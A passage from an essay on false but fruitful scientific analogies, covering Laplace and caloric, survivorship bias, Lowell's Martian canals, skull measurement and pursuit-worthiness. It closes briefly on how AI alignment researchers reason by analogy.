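Worrall and Elie Zahar gave a different reply in 2001. They kept the ordinary meaning of words for observable things, such as the brightness of a beam. The theory then becomes the claim that some unobserved things are related to each other, and to what we observe, in a certain pattern. This claim is no longer trivial, since it implies that glass reflects 4% of the light. But William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman had already argued in 1985 that such a claim adds only the number of unobserved things, again, to its observable predictions. Someone who thinks theories are only tools for prediction could accept such a claim.

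Other structural realists, including James Ladyman, say that structure covers what would happen as well as what does happen. If the glass had a refractive index of 2, it would reflect 11% of the light, and no list of actual pairs includes that fact. This seems the most promising reply, though it commits its defenders to facts about what would happen, which are hard to explain.

In Fresnel's case, physicists kept more than structure. They still think light is a transverse wave that carries energy and slows down in glass. Psillos even finds it plausible that "luminiferous ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since both carry light from its source to its destination. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that words are a poor guide to how much of a theory survives, because scientists can drop a word while keeping much of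 the theory, or keep the word while changing the theory radically.

### Laplace's speed of sound

Psillos instead divides a theory into the assumptions that produced its successes and those that contributed nothing to them. He tells them apart with the test for a working posit, adding the condition that no other reasonable assumption could take its place. He expects the assumptions that pass to survive, whether or not they concern structure. He claims that caloric theorists never needed the fluid for their successes. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003) that beliefs about the fluid were central to those successes.

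One of those successes was to correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound,

v = √(P/ρ)

where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. Newton assumed that squeezing air by 1% raises its pressure by 1%, which is true if the temperature stays the same. At 6 °C the formula gives 282 metres per second, but members of the French Academy had measured 337. According to Finn, in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, the discrepancy lasted for a century and a quarter. Newton added hypotheses to make up the difference, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange admitted that he could not explain it.

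Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), pointed out that air warms when something compresses it, and that a sound wave vibrates too fast for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the sound travels faster. The corrected formula is

v = √(γP/ρ)

where γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. With the modern value of 1.40, this gives 334 metres per second.

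Laplace used caloric to explain why air warms when compressed. He said that when air expands on heating, part of the caloric becomes latent, meaning it takes up room but does not affect a thermometer. Compression releases it again. In the 1820s he derived the gas laws by supposing that the caloric in neighbouring molecules makes them repel each other. The historian William Whewell wrote that this hypothesis depended entirely on heat being material.

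The corrected formula for the speed of sound requires only that compressed air warms up and that the heat has no time to escape, so it does not depend on caloric. Experimenters already knew that compression warms air, and the kinetic theory later explained that this happens because molecules speed up when they bounce off an advancing wall. Psillos is therefore right about the law, though caloric theory led Laplace to expect the warming and may have helped him see its importance.

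Chang has a stronger argument about Laplace's numerical check. Nobody had yet measured γ directly, so Laplace used an experiment by François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard, who had cooled equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees. Air at 1.36 times atmospheric pressure gave out 1.24 times as much heat as air at atmospheric pressure. Laplace assumed that air contains a definite quantity of heat, which at a given pressure is proportional to its volume. This implies that γ is 0.36/0.24, or 1.5, and that sound travels at about 345 metres per second, only 2.5% above the measured speed.

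But air does not contain a definite quantity of heat, because heat can turn into work. The measurement was also wrong. Air at 1.36 times the pressure has 1.36 times as many molecules in the same volume, and gives out very nearly 1.36 times as much heat. Putting that figure into Laplace's calculation makes γ equal to 1, which gives Newton's original speed. Laplace's good result in 1816 came from a false assumption about heat and an experimental error that happened to compensate for it, but his formula was right. In 1822 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter found γ to be about 1.37 by a more direct method, which gives a speed of 331 metres per second.

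Psillos likewise argued in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) that Carnot's theory did not depend on heat being a material substance. Strictly speaking this is true, but Carnot's proof does need heat to be conserved, so a false assumption did produce a success, even if it was not the assumption that heat is a substance.

Chang also denies that survival is a sign of truth. The ether, for example, survived the change from Fresnel's optics to Maxwell's electromagnetism, but physicists dropped it about forty years later. Equations may survive partly because they are convenient. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's own warning that, without a further argument, someone could dismiss the retention of structure as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice".

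### Working posits and hindsight

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) called such defences of realism Pyrrhic victories. Realists use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so it is no surprise that the two lists agree. If nobody at the time could have identified the parts that produced the successes, nobody can identify them in today's theories either, and realists cannot say which parts of today's theories to believe.

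Psillos replies that scientists make these distinctions themselves. He says that Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot trusted the laws of heat but were cautious about the fluid. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that historians can settle this part of the dispute by ordinary standards, judging how well each side reconstructs what Joseph Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material. But scientists' own judgements are not always reliable. Laudan recalls Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

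A reader can sometimes check without hindsight which assumptions a derivation can do without, but the test can give the wrong answer. In 1816 a careful reader could have seen that Laplace's formula follows from the warming of compressed air, whatever causes the warming. If the same reader had applied the test to Carnot's proof in 1824, he would have found that it needed the conservation of heat. By Psillos's rule he should then have believed that heat is conserved, which is false.

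Structural realists are no better able to predict which equations will last. Bohr's rule for angular momentum, mvr = nh/2π, and his formula for the energies of hydrogen are both equations, and he derived one from the other. Quantum mechanics kept the energies but changed the rule. Laplace had an equation for the repulsion between molecules containing caloric, which physicists dropped when they abandoned caloric.

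### Which results the structural account explains

The structural account works best where the lasting result is an equation about the target. It fits Maxwell's version of Ampère's law, whose terms stayed the same while the interpretation of the displacement current changed. It also fits Sommerfeld's formula, which follows from Dirac's theory without any orbits. However, the account does not explain how Sommerfeld found the right structure using incorrect physics.

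Structural realism understates what survived from the liquid drop model of the nucleus. Physicists kept the surface and electrical terms of Weizsäcker's formula, but they also kept the claims that nuclei have nearly constant density and that their particles attract only near neighbours. Both claims describe what a nucleus is like, and there is good evidence for both.

Tait's knot tables preserve none of the structure of atoms. Hydrogen and sodium do not differ as two knots do, and nothing about the order of the elements matches the order of the tables. The tables' accuracy is therefore no success for the vortex atom, and realists have no coincidence to explain. Likewise, the success of backpropagation does not support the analogy with brains, because backpropagation works because of calculus, regardless of how brains learn.

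Carnot left a law and a method of proof. A structural realist can count the law as a surviving relation between heat, work and temperature, even though Carnot had no formula for it. But his method of coupling two engines does not describe the world. It is therefore neither a true structure nor a true posit, so neither account of what survives covers it.

Both accounts also concern what to believe, and leave open how people find new equations. Maxwell considered that question in the 1850s, when physicists still compared light with vibrations in an elastic solid. Bokulich quotes his view that removing the comparison's "physical dress" might leave a set of truths based strictly on observation, but probably a less fertile one. Fresnel, for example, arrived at 1 + r = t by picturing something that moved on both sides of the glass.

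## Failed analogies and the bias in a list of successes

People who write about false analogies in science tend to choose Carnot, Maxwell and Bohr, because their work was fruitful. Anyone who looks for the causes of success in such a list risks *survivorship bias*, because the list leaves out people who did much the same thing and failed.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that scientists have relied on 200 false analogies, of which 20 proved fruitful, and that most of the 200 were mathematical:

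| Invented example | Fruitful | Failed | Total | Share that proved fruitful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 18 | 144 | 162 | 11% |
| Not mathematical | 2 | 36 | 38 | 5% |
| All | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |

Of the 20 successes, 90% were mathematical, but so were 80% of the failures. Overall, eight out of nine mathematical analogies failed. A historian who studies only the successes may still conclude that mathematics is what makes a false analogy fruitful.

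The mathematical analogies still did about twice as well as the others, but even this difference could be due to chance, because it depends on only two successes. If every analogy in the example had a one-in-ten chance of success, two or fewer of the 38 non-mathematical ones would succeed about a quarter of the time.

Forgetting failed analogies makes false analogies seem more fruitful than they are. If 20 of 200 false analogies succeed, but historians remember all 20 successes and only 20 of the 180 failures, false analogies will seem to work 50% of the time instead of 10%.

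Nobody keeps a list of failed analogies, and a few known failures are not enough to calculate how often analogies succeed or fail. But they can show whether a supposed cause of success was also present in analogies that failed. For instance, Kelvin's vortex atom failed as physics even though it was as mathematical as anything Maxwell did.

### Canals on Mars

When Giovanni Schiaparelli reported lines on Mars in 1877, he called them *canali*, an Italian word that can mean natural channels. Percival Lowell, a wealthy American, founded an observatory in Arizona in 1894 largely to study the lines, which he believed were artificial canals. Molinari contrasts Lowell's canals with Carnot's engines.

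Lowell thought the lines on Mars were too straight to be rivers. The planet seemed to be drying out, the lines seemed to darken as the polar ice melted, and they met at dark spots that he took for oases. People on Earth dig canals to bring water to dry land, so he inferred that Martians had done the same. A canal visible from Earth would have to be absurdly wide, but Lowell said astronomers were seeing the strip of vegetation along its banks, not the water.

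Lowell's argument that the lines on Mars were irrigation canals would have been reasonable if the lines had existed. In 1903 Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans reported an experiment in which schoolboys copied pictures of Mars from various distances. Some drew straight lines where the pictures had only scattered spots and shading, because the eye tends to join up faint details. In 1965 the spacecraft Mariner 4 photographed part of the planet from close by and found craters but no canals. Lowell understood irrigation on Earth, the source of his analogy, well enough, but he was wrong about the target, since most of what he wanted to explain was an illusion. Bohr, by contrast, started from wavelengths that any competent laboratory could measure.

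Lowell's analogy could count as fruitful under a broad definition. From 1912 Vesto Slipher measured the speeds of spiral nebulae at Lowell's observatory, and his measurements later helped astronomers discover that the universe is expanding. Lowell might not have built the observatory without his interest in the canals. But the canals had no bearing on what Slipher measured, whereas Tait wanted a complete list of knots because of the vortex atom. If an analogy counts as fruitful because it led someone to pay for a telescope, then almost any well-funded mistake will count too. A broad definition would also favour famous theories, because historians know their by-products much better than those of obscure ones.

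### Skulls, race and sex

The historian Nancy Stepan showed in 1986 that nineteenth-century anthropologists modelled their attempts to rank the sexes on their ranking of human races. They held that women of the supposedly higher races resembled men of the supposedly lower ones, and looked for the resemblance in their skulls.

Gould (1980), in *Women's Brains*, describes skull measurement as the most respected part of the study of the human body and names the French surgeon Paul Broca as its leader. According to SHiPS's *Sex & Objectivity*, a teaching resource, anthropologists used over 600 instruments, and one researcher claimed that a proper study required more than 5,000 measurements of each skull. They first measured skull volume, which let them class women with infants and with the races they considered inferior.

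But brain volume depends on body size. Broca's 292 male brains weighed 1,325 grams on average and his 140 female brains 1,144 grams, a difference of 181 grams. When Gould allowed for height and age, the difference fell to 113 grams, and he thought that further corrections would reduce it more. Broca knew that women were smaller, but he saw little need to correct for body size because he was already sure that women were less intelligent. His measurements therefore couldn't count against the belief they were supposed to test.

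Measuring brain weight as a fraction of body weight didn't help either, since by that standard women do at least as well as men. Anthropologists could always switch to the jaw, the forehead or some other ratio. In France, René Verneau and Georges Hervé listed certain skeletal traits as marks of an African racial type in either sex, while Léonce Manouvrier listed the same traits as marks of the female sex in any race. Around 1900 the English mathematician Alice Lee estimated the skull capacities of 35 anatomists at a scientific meeting and found that one of the most distinguished had the smallest.

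In most of the successful cases, people knew the source of the analogy well. Engineers understood waterwheels, and astronomers could calculate orbits. But the anthropologists who used their beliefs about race to interpret women's skulls were relying on a false theory, and the result seemed to confirm their beliefs about both race and women.

Sullivan-Clarke (2015), in *Scientific Practice and Analogical Reasoning*, builds on Stepan's work and calls this the problem of *ingrained analogy*, in which a scientific community takes a comparison so much for granted that it treats the supposed likenesses as facts. Her own nineteenth-century example is a related comparison of human races to separate species, which guided Samuel Morton's measurements of skulls in Philadelphia. She argues that this research led to social policies that harmed large numbers of Americans.

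Sullivan-Clarke thinks that Darwin, by contrast, was lucky that critics attacked his comparison between natural selection and animal breeding, which meant he had to keep defending it. This is plausible, though it's hard to tell how much difference the criticism made, because Darwin's comparison was also much closer to the truth.

The study of skulls failed even though it had careful instruments, many measurements and the respect of other scientists. These advantages alone therefore can't explain why other analogies succeeded.

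### Heat as a kind of light

The wave theory of heat is harder to classify. Brush's *The Wave Theory of Heat* describes how it became popular after 1830, between the caloric theory and modern thermodynamics. Around that time the Italian physicist Macedonio Melloni studied radiant heat, the kind that crosses a room from a fire. He and others found that it can be reflected, refracted and polarised, just as light can. Physicists had recently accepted that light is a vibration of the ether, so many concluded that heat is one too.

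The comparison with light was right for radiant heat, apart from the ether, because radiant heat is infrared light. The mistake was extending it to the heat inside a kettle or a brick. In the wave theory of heat, the atoms of a hot body vibrate about fixed positions and pass their vibrations to one another through the ether. Physicists later dropped the ether from their account of heat in ordinary matter and concluded that the atoms of a gas move freely.

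The French physicist André-Marie Ampère saw a difficulty in treating heat as a wave. A wave of light or sound leaves the medium behind it at rest, but when heat spreads along an iron bar, the end that was hottest stays hotter than the rest. He proposed that each atom gives up its vibration gradually. If the flow between two groups of atoms is proportional to the difference in their vibrational energy, and that difference is proportional to the difference in temperature, the result is Fourier's equation for the conduction of heat. But Fourier already had the equation, and Ampère admitted that one could also derive it in terms of quantities of caloric. Brush found nobody in the next decade who derived a measurable consequence that the caloric theory lacked.

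By that standard the theory was unfruitful. But Brush thinks it helped physicists accept the conservation of energy by getting them used to thinking of heat as motion. The historian Thomas Kuhn had named twelve people who discovered all or part of that principle, and Brush finds the influence of radiant heat most clearly in four of them: Carnot, Karl Friedrich Mohr, William Grove and Hermann von Helmholtz. Carnot reasoned in his private notes that light is a vibration and radiant heat travels with it at the same speed, so radiant heat must be a vibration too. He added that a motion cannot produce matter, so the heat that this vibration produces in a body must also be the result of motion.

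For the other eight, the influence was weak or absent. James Joule came to regard radiant heat as irrelevant to his work, and Julius Robert Mayer distrusted all such pictures. Since these two were among the most important of the twelve, physicists would almost certainly have discovered the conservation of energy without the wave theory. The analogy was fruitful in that it contributed to a lasting result, but it was dispensable. Someone filling in a real version of the table could reasonably put it in either column.

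### Luck or skill in Carnot's case

The bias matters most to people who hope to learn a method from the successes. In an online essay about Carnot's debt to his father's theory of machines, Adam Shimi asked how anyone could be so right on such poor foundations, and hoped to find mental habits that others could copy. A reader replied that there might be nothing to copy, because perhaps a thousand people had each tried an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and Carnot's happened to be right.

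If a thousand people each make an independent attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. In that case, we would learn as much from any of the thousand as from Carnot, and perhaps more from those who went wrong, because we could see from their mistakes what people can't foresee.

Shimi replied that there are far too many possible ideas for this to work. If people sampled them blindly, each attempt might have a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance of success, and even a thousand attempts would almost certainly fail. Something must have narrowed the search before Sadi Carnot began, and Shimi thought it was mostly Lazare Carnot's study of how machines waste motion.

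The commenter agreed that scientists consider only ideas that already seem plausible, and that they draw on a great deal of evidence to judge this. But Carnot's rivals chose their ideas in the same way, so this gives no reason to think that his idea looked better than theirs in 1824.

Another reader asked why the evidence should raise the odds from 10⁻⁶⁰ to one in a thousand but no higher. The commenter admitted choosing that figure to match a guess at the number of competing ideas, given that one of them worked. The commenter added that even very able scientists often try ideas that fail, so their odds can't usually be close to certainty. The case would have been different if Carnot had predicted that this particular theorem would transform the subject and had not said the same about ideas that came to nothing.

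The commenter is right that ruling out blind guessing does not rule out luck. The figure of a thousand is less convincing if it means a thousand people looking for a general limit on heat engines, because Thomas Tredgold's handbook suggests that even engineers who knew the machines well were not asking that question. If only twenty people were asking it, the same reasoning gives Carnot a one-in-twenty chance. The figure is easier to defend if it counts doubtful analogies throughout science, most of them about other subjects. People discuss Carnot's analogy today because it worked, so this larger group is the relevant one for explaining why a false analogy succeeded.

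Shimi also pointed out that nobody else found Carnot's result in about 25 years, although he guessed that engineers rediscovered other facts about steam engines many times. The commenter replied with another invented rate. If people produce ten plausible theories a year and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the average wait for the right one is a hundred years. At that rate, the chance that 25 years pass without a rediscovery is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%.

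The lack of a rediscovery is therefore little evidence against luck, but it is evidence against the view that the result was easy. If each of those 250 theories had had a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the result, the probability of no rediscovery would be less than 1%. Even this assumes that people were trying, and the period for a fair test was shorter than 25 years, because Émile Clapeyron published a mathematical version of Carnot's theory in 1834. After that, a physicist could read about the result instead of rediscovering it.

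Brush reports that all but two of the twelve people Kuhn links to the discovery of energy conservation published between 1837 and 1847, probably for the most part independently. When so many people arrive at the same idea in ten years, something they have in common must have made it easier to find. No similar group arrived at Carnot's limit, so whatever helped him was not widely shared. It may have been his father's book or luck, and the lack of other discoverers would be about equally likely either way.

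Repeated success would be better evidence of skill, but Kelvin's record is mixed. His early comparison of heat flow with electrical attraction succeeded and his later vortex atom failed, though he had not become worse at mathematics in between. The first comparison probably did not succeed just because he had a talent for analogy.

### Recording analogies as they happen

One way to avoid choosing only successful analogies is to record scientists before anyone knows how their work will turn out. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a leading American university. He recorded the weekly meetings where scientists presented unfinished work and reasoned aloud about it, and he interviewed participants before and after. He then noted every analogy in the transcripts, whether or not it proved useful.

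In 16 of these meetings, four from each laboratory, he counted 99 analogies, about six a meeting. Only two drew on anything outside biology. The others compared, for example, a gene in one organism with a similar gene in another, or an experiment that had gone wrong with one that had worked. The scientists used such comparisons to form hypotheses, plan experiments and fix failed ones. They used more distant analogies mostly to explain ideas they already had.

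Dunbar also saw two of the laboratories run into the same problem, a protein that stuck to a filter. The members of one group had worked on many different organisms. They suggested analogies to problems they had met elsewhere and found a solution during the meeting. The other group, all experts on the same bacterium, used hardly any analogies and took weeks of trial and error. Two laboratories are too few to show whether the analogies or the wider experience led to the faster solution.

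These results suggest that comparisons as distant as an engine and a waterfall play little part in everyday research. Such comparisons may still matter in rare upheavals, since 16 meetings are unlikely to include one. Dunbar also picked laboratories with strong reputations, so his sample still favored successful scientists, though not successful ideas. And he did not sort the 99 analogies into true and false and follow them for decades, as a real version of the table would require.

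### Which analogy gets the credit

When Dunbar later asked the scientists how they had reached an idea, they often could not remember the analogies he had on tape. He compared these analogies to scaffolding, which builders take down when the building is finished. A historian who works from published papers and memoirs will therefore miss many analogies that helped, and may give too much credit to the few that make a good story. August Kekulé published his ring structure for benzene in 1865, but did not tell an audience until 1890 that he had dreamed of a snake with its tail in its mouth. He may well have had the dream, but nobody can check what it contributed to his discovery.

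Scientists also usually have several analogies at once, and someone who knows the outcome can choose the one that best resembles it. Textbooks credit Carnot's waterfall, while Norton credits Lazare's machines. Chalmers and Siegel disagree about whether to credit the elastic cells or what Maxwell already believed about electricity. These disputes are reasonable, but both are about successes, and few people put as much effort into working out which of Lowell's comparisons misled him most.

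Failures can also disappear from history. Brush calls the wave theory of heat a forgotten stage, and blames two myths that leave it out, which he traces partly to Kelvin. One is that Rumford and Davy established around 1800 that heat is motion. The other is that most physicists believed in caloric until thermodynamics replaced it.

Later historians supported the second myth by citing an encyclopaedia article on heat printed in 1856. Brush found that most of the article had already appeared in the 1842 edition, and that its author drops the caloric theory after the opening paragraphs and favours explaining heat by vibrations in a subtle fluid.

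## Signs by which a fruitful analogy might be recognised in advance

Scientists usually have to decide whether to work on an analogy long before anyone knows whether it is true. When George Gamow compared the nucleus to a drop of water, nobody could have known that the comparison would help explain fission ten years later. Physicists still had to judge whether it was more worth pursuing than other models.

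### Why a doubtful model can be worth the work

Ernest Rutherford wrote in 1930 that Gamow's model was "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but interesting as the first attempt to explain the masses of nuclei. In 2020 the philosopher Rune Nyrup, in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, argued that the analogy gave physicists a good reason to work on the model without making it any more likely to be true.

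His reason is that physicists already understood how to model a drop. Adapting those models to the nucleus would take less time than inventing a new kind. If the adapted model worked, physicists would quickly understand why, because they already knew what surface tension does. Equations made specially for the nucleus might fit the masses equally well, but physicists would first have to learn how the equations behave.

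Nyrup also considers whether the attraction was unification, the hope of explaining two subjects with one theory. He accepts this for the billiard-ball model of gases, which seemed likely to bring heat under the laws of mechanics. But nobody in 1930 expected a single theory of water and nuclei, since the two would clearly need very different explanations.

Norman Campbell thought theories needed analogies, but he did not think analogies made theories easier to find. In his view, it was easy to find a theory that implies the known laws, and hard to find one that also has a suitable analogy. He wrote that treating analogy as an aid to invention was "as absurd as to regard melody as an aid to the composition of sonatas". Nyrup replies in an earlier version of his argument, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, that scientists often do not lack ideas, and that when they have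 too many possible models, they need a way to find one worth their time.

### Whether a good analogy also makes its conclusion plausible

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, thinks a good analogy gives some reason to believe its conclusion. He illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a perimeter of 20, the square has the largest area. If the sides are 5 + d and 5 − d, the area is 25 − d², which is largest when d is zero. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume.

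Bartha asks what the proof about rectangles depends on, and whether anything known about boxes rules out a counterpart, rather than counting the ways in which boxes are like rectangles. If nothing rules one out, the guess is plausible. By "plausible" he often means only that the guess passes a first screening and deserves investigation, which he keeps separate from any degree of probability. But he also says that a plausible hypothesis has some support even before anyone tests it.

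Nyrup doubts that this explains the liquid drop. It isn't clear that physicists in 1930 thought the drop much more probable than other possible models. Their decision to work on it doesn't show that they did, because people also consider the resources the work requires and how much they might learn. A higher probability can even make a hypothesis less worth testing. If an experiment would quickly expose a false hypothesis but could hardly ever confirm a true one, then the more probable the hypothesis is, the less likely anyone is to learn something from the experiment.

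These are good objections to treating pursuit as a matter of probability alone, but Nyrup still needs something like Bartha's screening. Borrowed methods save no work if the comparison has no chance of success. An ornithologist may have good methods for studying why swans flock, but applying them to line segments would be pointless. Bartha's test can rule out such a comparison, and Nyrup's argument then helps to choose among those that remain.

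However, Bartha's test would not have distinguished Carnot's analogy from Kelvin's, because both would have passed. In 1824 few physicists saw any reason to doubt that heat flows through an engine undiminished, and in 1867 nobody had shown that vortex rings are unstable.

### Putting a value on pursuit

Nyrup's formula for the value of pursuing a hypothesis covers both the case where it is true and the case where it is false. In each case it multiplies the value of ending up with a given belief by the chance of doing so, then adds the results and subtracts the cost of the work. He takes the general idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote about the economy of research. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, also draw on Peirce for their account of the costs and benefits of scientific ideas. A simpler rule is

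V = pW − C − qH

where V is the value of the work, p the chance that it produces a lasting result, W the worth of that result, C the cost, q the chance that the work misleads people, and H the harm if it does.

Suppose that a physicist can either invent a new model of the nucleus or adapt an existing model of a liquid drop, and that a lasting result would be worth 200 months of work. Either model has a 10% chance of producing a lasting result and a 20% chance of misleading people and wasting 15 months. Inventing a model takes 24 months, so its expected value is 20 − 24 − 3, or −7 months. Adapting one takes 12 months, so its expected value is 20 − 12 − 3, or +5 months. The analogy makes the work worthwhile by halving the time it takes, although the chance of success is still 10%. But if physicists trusted the analogy so much that an error would waste 60 months, the expected value of adapting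 the model would be 20 − 12 − 12, or −4 months.

These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows p or W, so the rule is more useful for comparing two projects than for judging one by itself. If both projects have about the same chance of an equally valuable result, p and W cancel, and one only has to compare the costs and the risk of being misled.

In this simpler rule, p includes any lasting result, even one that does not depend on the hypothesis being true. In principle that includes Tait's knot tables, though Kelvin could hardly have allowed for them in 1867. Nyrup's formula would leave them out because it counts only the value of being right or wrong about the hypothesis.

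### What the alchemists' analogies lacked

Gentner and Jeziorski list six principles that modern scientists follow when they reason by analogy, usually without stating them:

1. Each thing in the source corresponds to one thing in the target, and the relations between them match.
2. Relations matter, but the appearance of the things does not.
3. A connected system of relations is better than a few isolated ones.
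4. Other links between source and target do not strengthen the analogy. For example, the sun consists of atoms, but this does not make an atom more like the solar system.
5. One should not mix analogies from different sources.
6. An analogy between two things is not evidence that one causes the other.

Alchemists often broke the first of these rules. One tenth- or eleventh-century manuscript compares an egg to the four elements, and matches the shell both with earth and with copper, iron, tin and lead. It then compares the egg to a seed with a skin, flesh and soul. Some later alchemists believed in three basic principles instead of four elements, which they matched with the shell, white and yolk. If an egg can represent either three ingredients or four, it can't help us decide how many there are.

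Robert Boyle used almost as many comparisons as the alchemists did, but he kept to one pattern. In a book of 1690, he wanted to show that tiny moving particles can have large effects if they get inside a body. He described ants clearing away a heap of their eggs, each carrying one, and wind passing through a tree and stripping its leaves. He also thought that particles of fire enter a knife held in a flame and set the metal's particles moving. He was wrong about the particles of fire, but the particles of hot metal do move faster.

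According to Gentner and Jeziorski, Carnot's comparison of heat with falling water satisfies all six principles, although it was false. Kelvin's vortex atom seems to satisfy them too. The principles can rule out comparisons like the alchemists', which are too loose to be proved wrong, but they cannot show which of the remaining analogies are fruitful.

Bartha also criticises the third principle with an example about life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. The cold Mars of today matches the lakes more systematically than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer and therefore better suited to life. Cold makes life harder, so a match in coldness does not strengthen the argument.

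### When only the mathematics matches

In the early 1960s, particle physicists believed that in theories of the kind that describe electromagnetism, the particles that carry forces had to be massless, like the photon. Breaking the symmetry of such a theory seemed to require more massless particles, which experiments had not found.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, suggested a way to avoid the unwanted massless particles. Inside a superconductor, photons behave as if they had mass, and the massless particles do not appear. Yoichiro Nambu had already applied the theory of superconductors to particle physics in 1960. Condensed Concepts (2025), a physics blog, quotes his remark that "we have only to replace" some terms with others. For example, he replaced the energy gap in a superconductor with the mass of particles such as the proton.

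Fraser, in *The non-miraculous success of formal analogies in quantum theories*, sets out the match between a model of superconductors and the one named after Peter Higgs. The energy available in a superconductor near the temperature at which it loses its resistance is

F = F_n + a|ψ|² + (b/2)|ψ|⁴

where F_n is the value for the ordinary metal, ψ describes the superconducting electrons collectively, and a and b depend on the temperature. The energy of the Higgs field φ contains the terms

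V = μ²|φ|² + λ|φ|⁴

If μ² is −2 and λ is 1, V is 0 when there is no field but −1 when |φ|² is 1. The lowest-energy state therefore contains a field, and particles that interact with this field have mass. Similarly, superconducting electrons appear when a is negative.

Superconductivity and the Higgs mechanism share similar equations but differ physically. A metal becomes superconducting as it cools, whereas the Higgs model has no counterpart to temperature. *The Higgs mechanism and superconductivity* (Fraser and Koberinski, 2016) adds that symmetry breaking is a causal process that takes time in a superconductor but not in the Standard Model, and concludes that the analogy is purely formal. Fraser traces much of the likeness to physicists' use of the same approximation in both cases, which keeps only the second and fourth powers of the field.

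Fraser's *Formal analogies in the development of electromagnetism and the Higgs model* explains why the comparison with superconductors was still useful. Physicists had a clear physical picture of superconductors, which made it easier to see what the equations allowed, including force-carrying particles with mass. Particle physicists did not accept the superconductor as proof, because the theory of superconductors does not include relativity. Models that included relativity and had the same feature convinced them. Experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

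This supports Nyrup's view that an analogy can be valuable for the methods it brings. It need not count against Hesse and Bartha, who both denied that a purely formal analogy can make a conclusion in physics plausible. Physicists first learned from the superconductor what a certain kind of mathematics permits, and a formal likeness is enough for that. They needed experiments to find out whether that mathematics applies in nature. The analogy was also not false in the sense used here, as long as physicists relied only on the equations.

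### Five signs and when people could see them

Each of these signs fits some of the fruitful cases, but none fits all of them:

| Sign | Where it works | Where it fails | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations precise enough to calculate with | Maxwell's cells; Bohr's orbits | Kelvin's vortex atom was precise but sterile in physics | At the time |
| A check that does not depend on the analogy | Hydrogen's spectrum for Bohr; nuclear masses for the liquid drop | Nicholson matched measured lines using elements that do not exist | At the time, though a bad check can look good |
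| A derivation that works without the false part | Laplace's formula for the speed of sound | Carnot's proof needed heat to be conserved | Mostly afterwards |
| Users who are ready to drop the picture | Maxwell and his idle wheels | Hinton persisted with neural networks partly because of the brain | Partly at the time |
| Survival of de-idealisation | Bohr's correction for the moving nucleus | Sommerfeld's formula, if one adds waves but not spin | Within months for Bohr, after a century for Kelvin |

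Precision can make a poor analogy more attractive. Molinari thinks physicists took the vortex atom seriously for more than a decade after Kelvin lost faith in it, partly because it was so mathematical and partly because it had no strong rival. A stricter sign would require a number that someone can measure. Kelvin's theory would fail this test because nobody could calculate the spectrum of a knot, but he could not have known in 1867 how hard that would be. Carnot's analogy would also fail, because he had no formula for his limit.

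The most useful sign is probably an independent check that the analogy could fail. The anthropologists who measured skulls never allowed their analogy to fail. Even a good check may not be available in time. The engines of the 1820s were so far below Carnot's limit on efficiency that nobody could have tested the limit by measuring them.

One can't tell whether a result depends on the false part of an analogy without knowing which part is false. Carnot's argument relied on the caloric theory throughout, and nobody in 1824 could have known which step would fail. A careful reader could still have listed the doubtful assumptions and looked for another proof. Carnot did part of this in his footnote, so later physicists knew what they had to repair.

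It is hard to judge from what people write how ready they are to drop an analogy. Maxwell disowned his idle wheels but still believed in a mechanical medium. Sticking stubbornly to an analogy can also help, as it did for neural networks.

De-idealisation can mislead people if they correct only one error. A physicist who added waves but not spin to Sommerfeld's theory might have rejected a formula that was right.

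All five signs come from cases whose outcomes are already known, so their fit with those cases is weak evidence that they would work on new ones. But an independent check is worth having even if it is a poor guide to whether an analogy will succeed, because it reduces the harm of being wrong. Alfred Fowler's measurements of ionised helium let him challenge Bohr's formula within months of its publication, so physicists would have lost little time if Bohr had been wrong about helium.

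## Judging AI alignment analogies before their truth is known

AI alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, often reason by analogy because some of the systems they worry about do not exist yet.

Adam Shimi, who looked for lessons in Carnot's success, thinks doubtful ideas can still move AI alignment forward. In his 2022 essay *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. He noted that Copernicus's astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. He took his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimi encouraged researchers to try odd analogies, though he expected most to be garbage.

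But this can excuse any idea. Anyone with enough imagination can describe a future in which a bad idea leads to a good one, and if it leads nowhere, they can say it needs more time. A commenter on the essay replied that a lot of garbage had also looked like garbage at first, and asked whether the good ideas had any recognisable qualities at the time. Another comment pointed out that alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, so an idea that turns out to be useful for something else is not good enough. By that standard, Tait's knot tables would not make up for the failure of the vortex atom.

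Shimi also wanted researchers to learn from their mistakes as fast as they can. To find those mistakes, they need analogies that lead to testable claims. The comparison between AI training and evolution has led to several such claims.

### From natural selection to unintended goals

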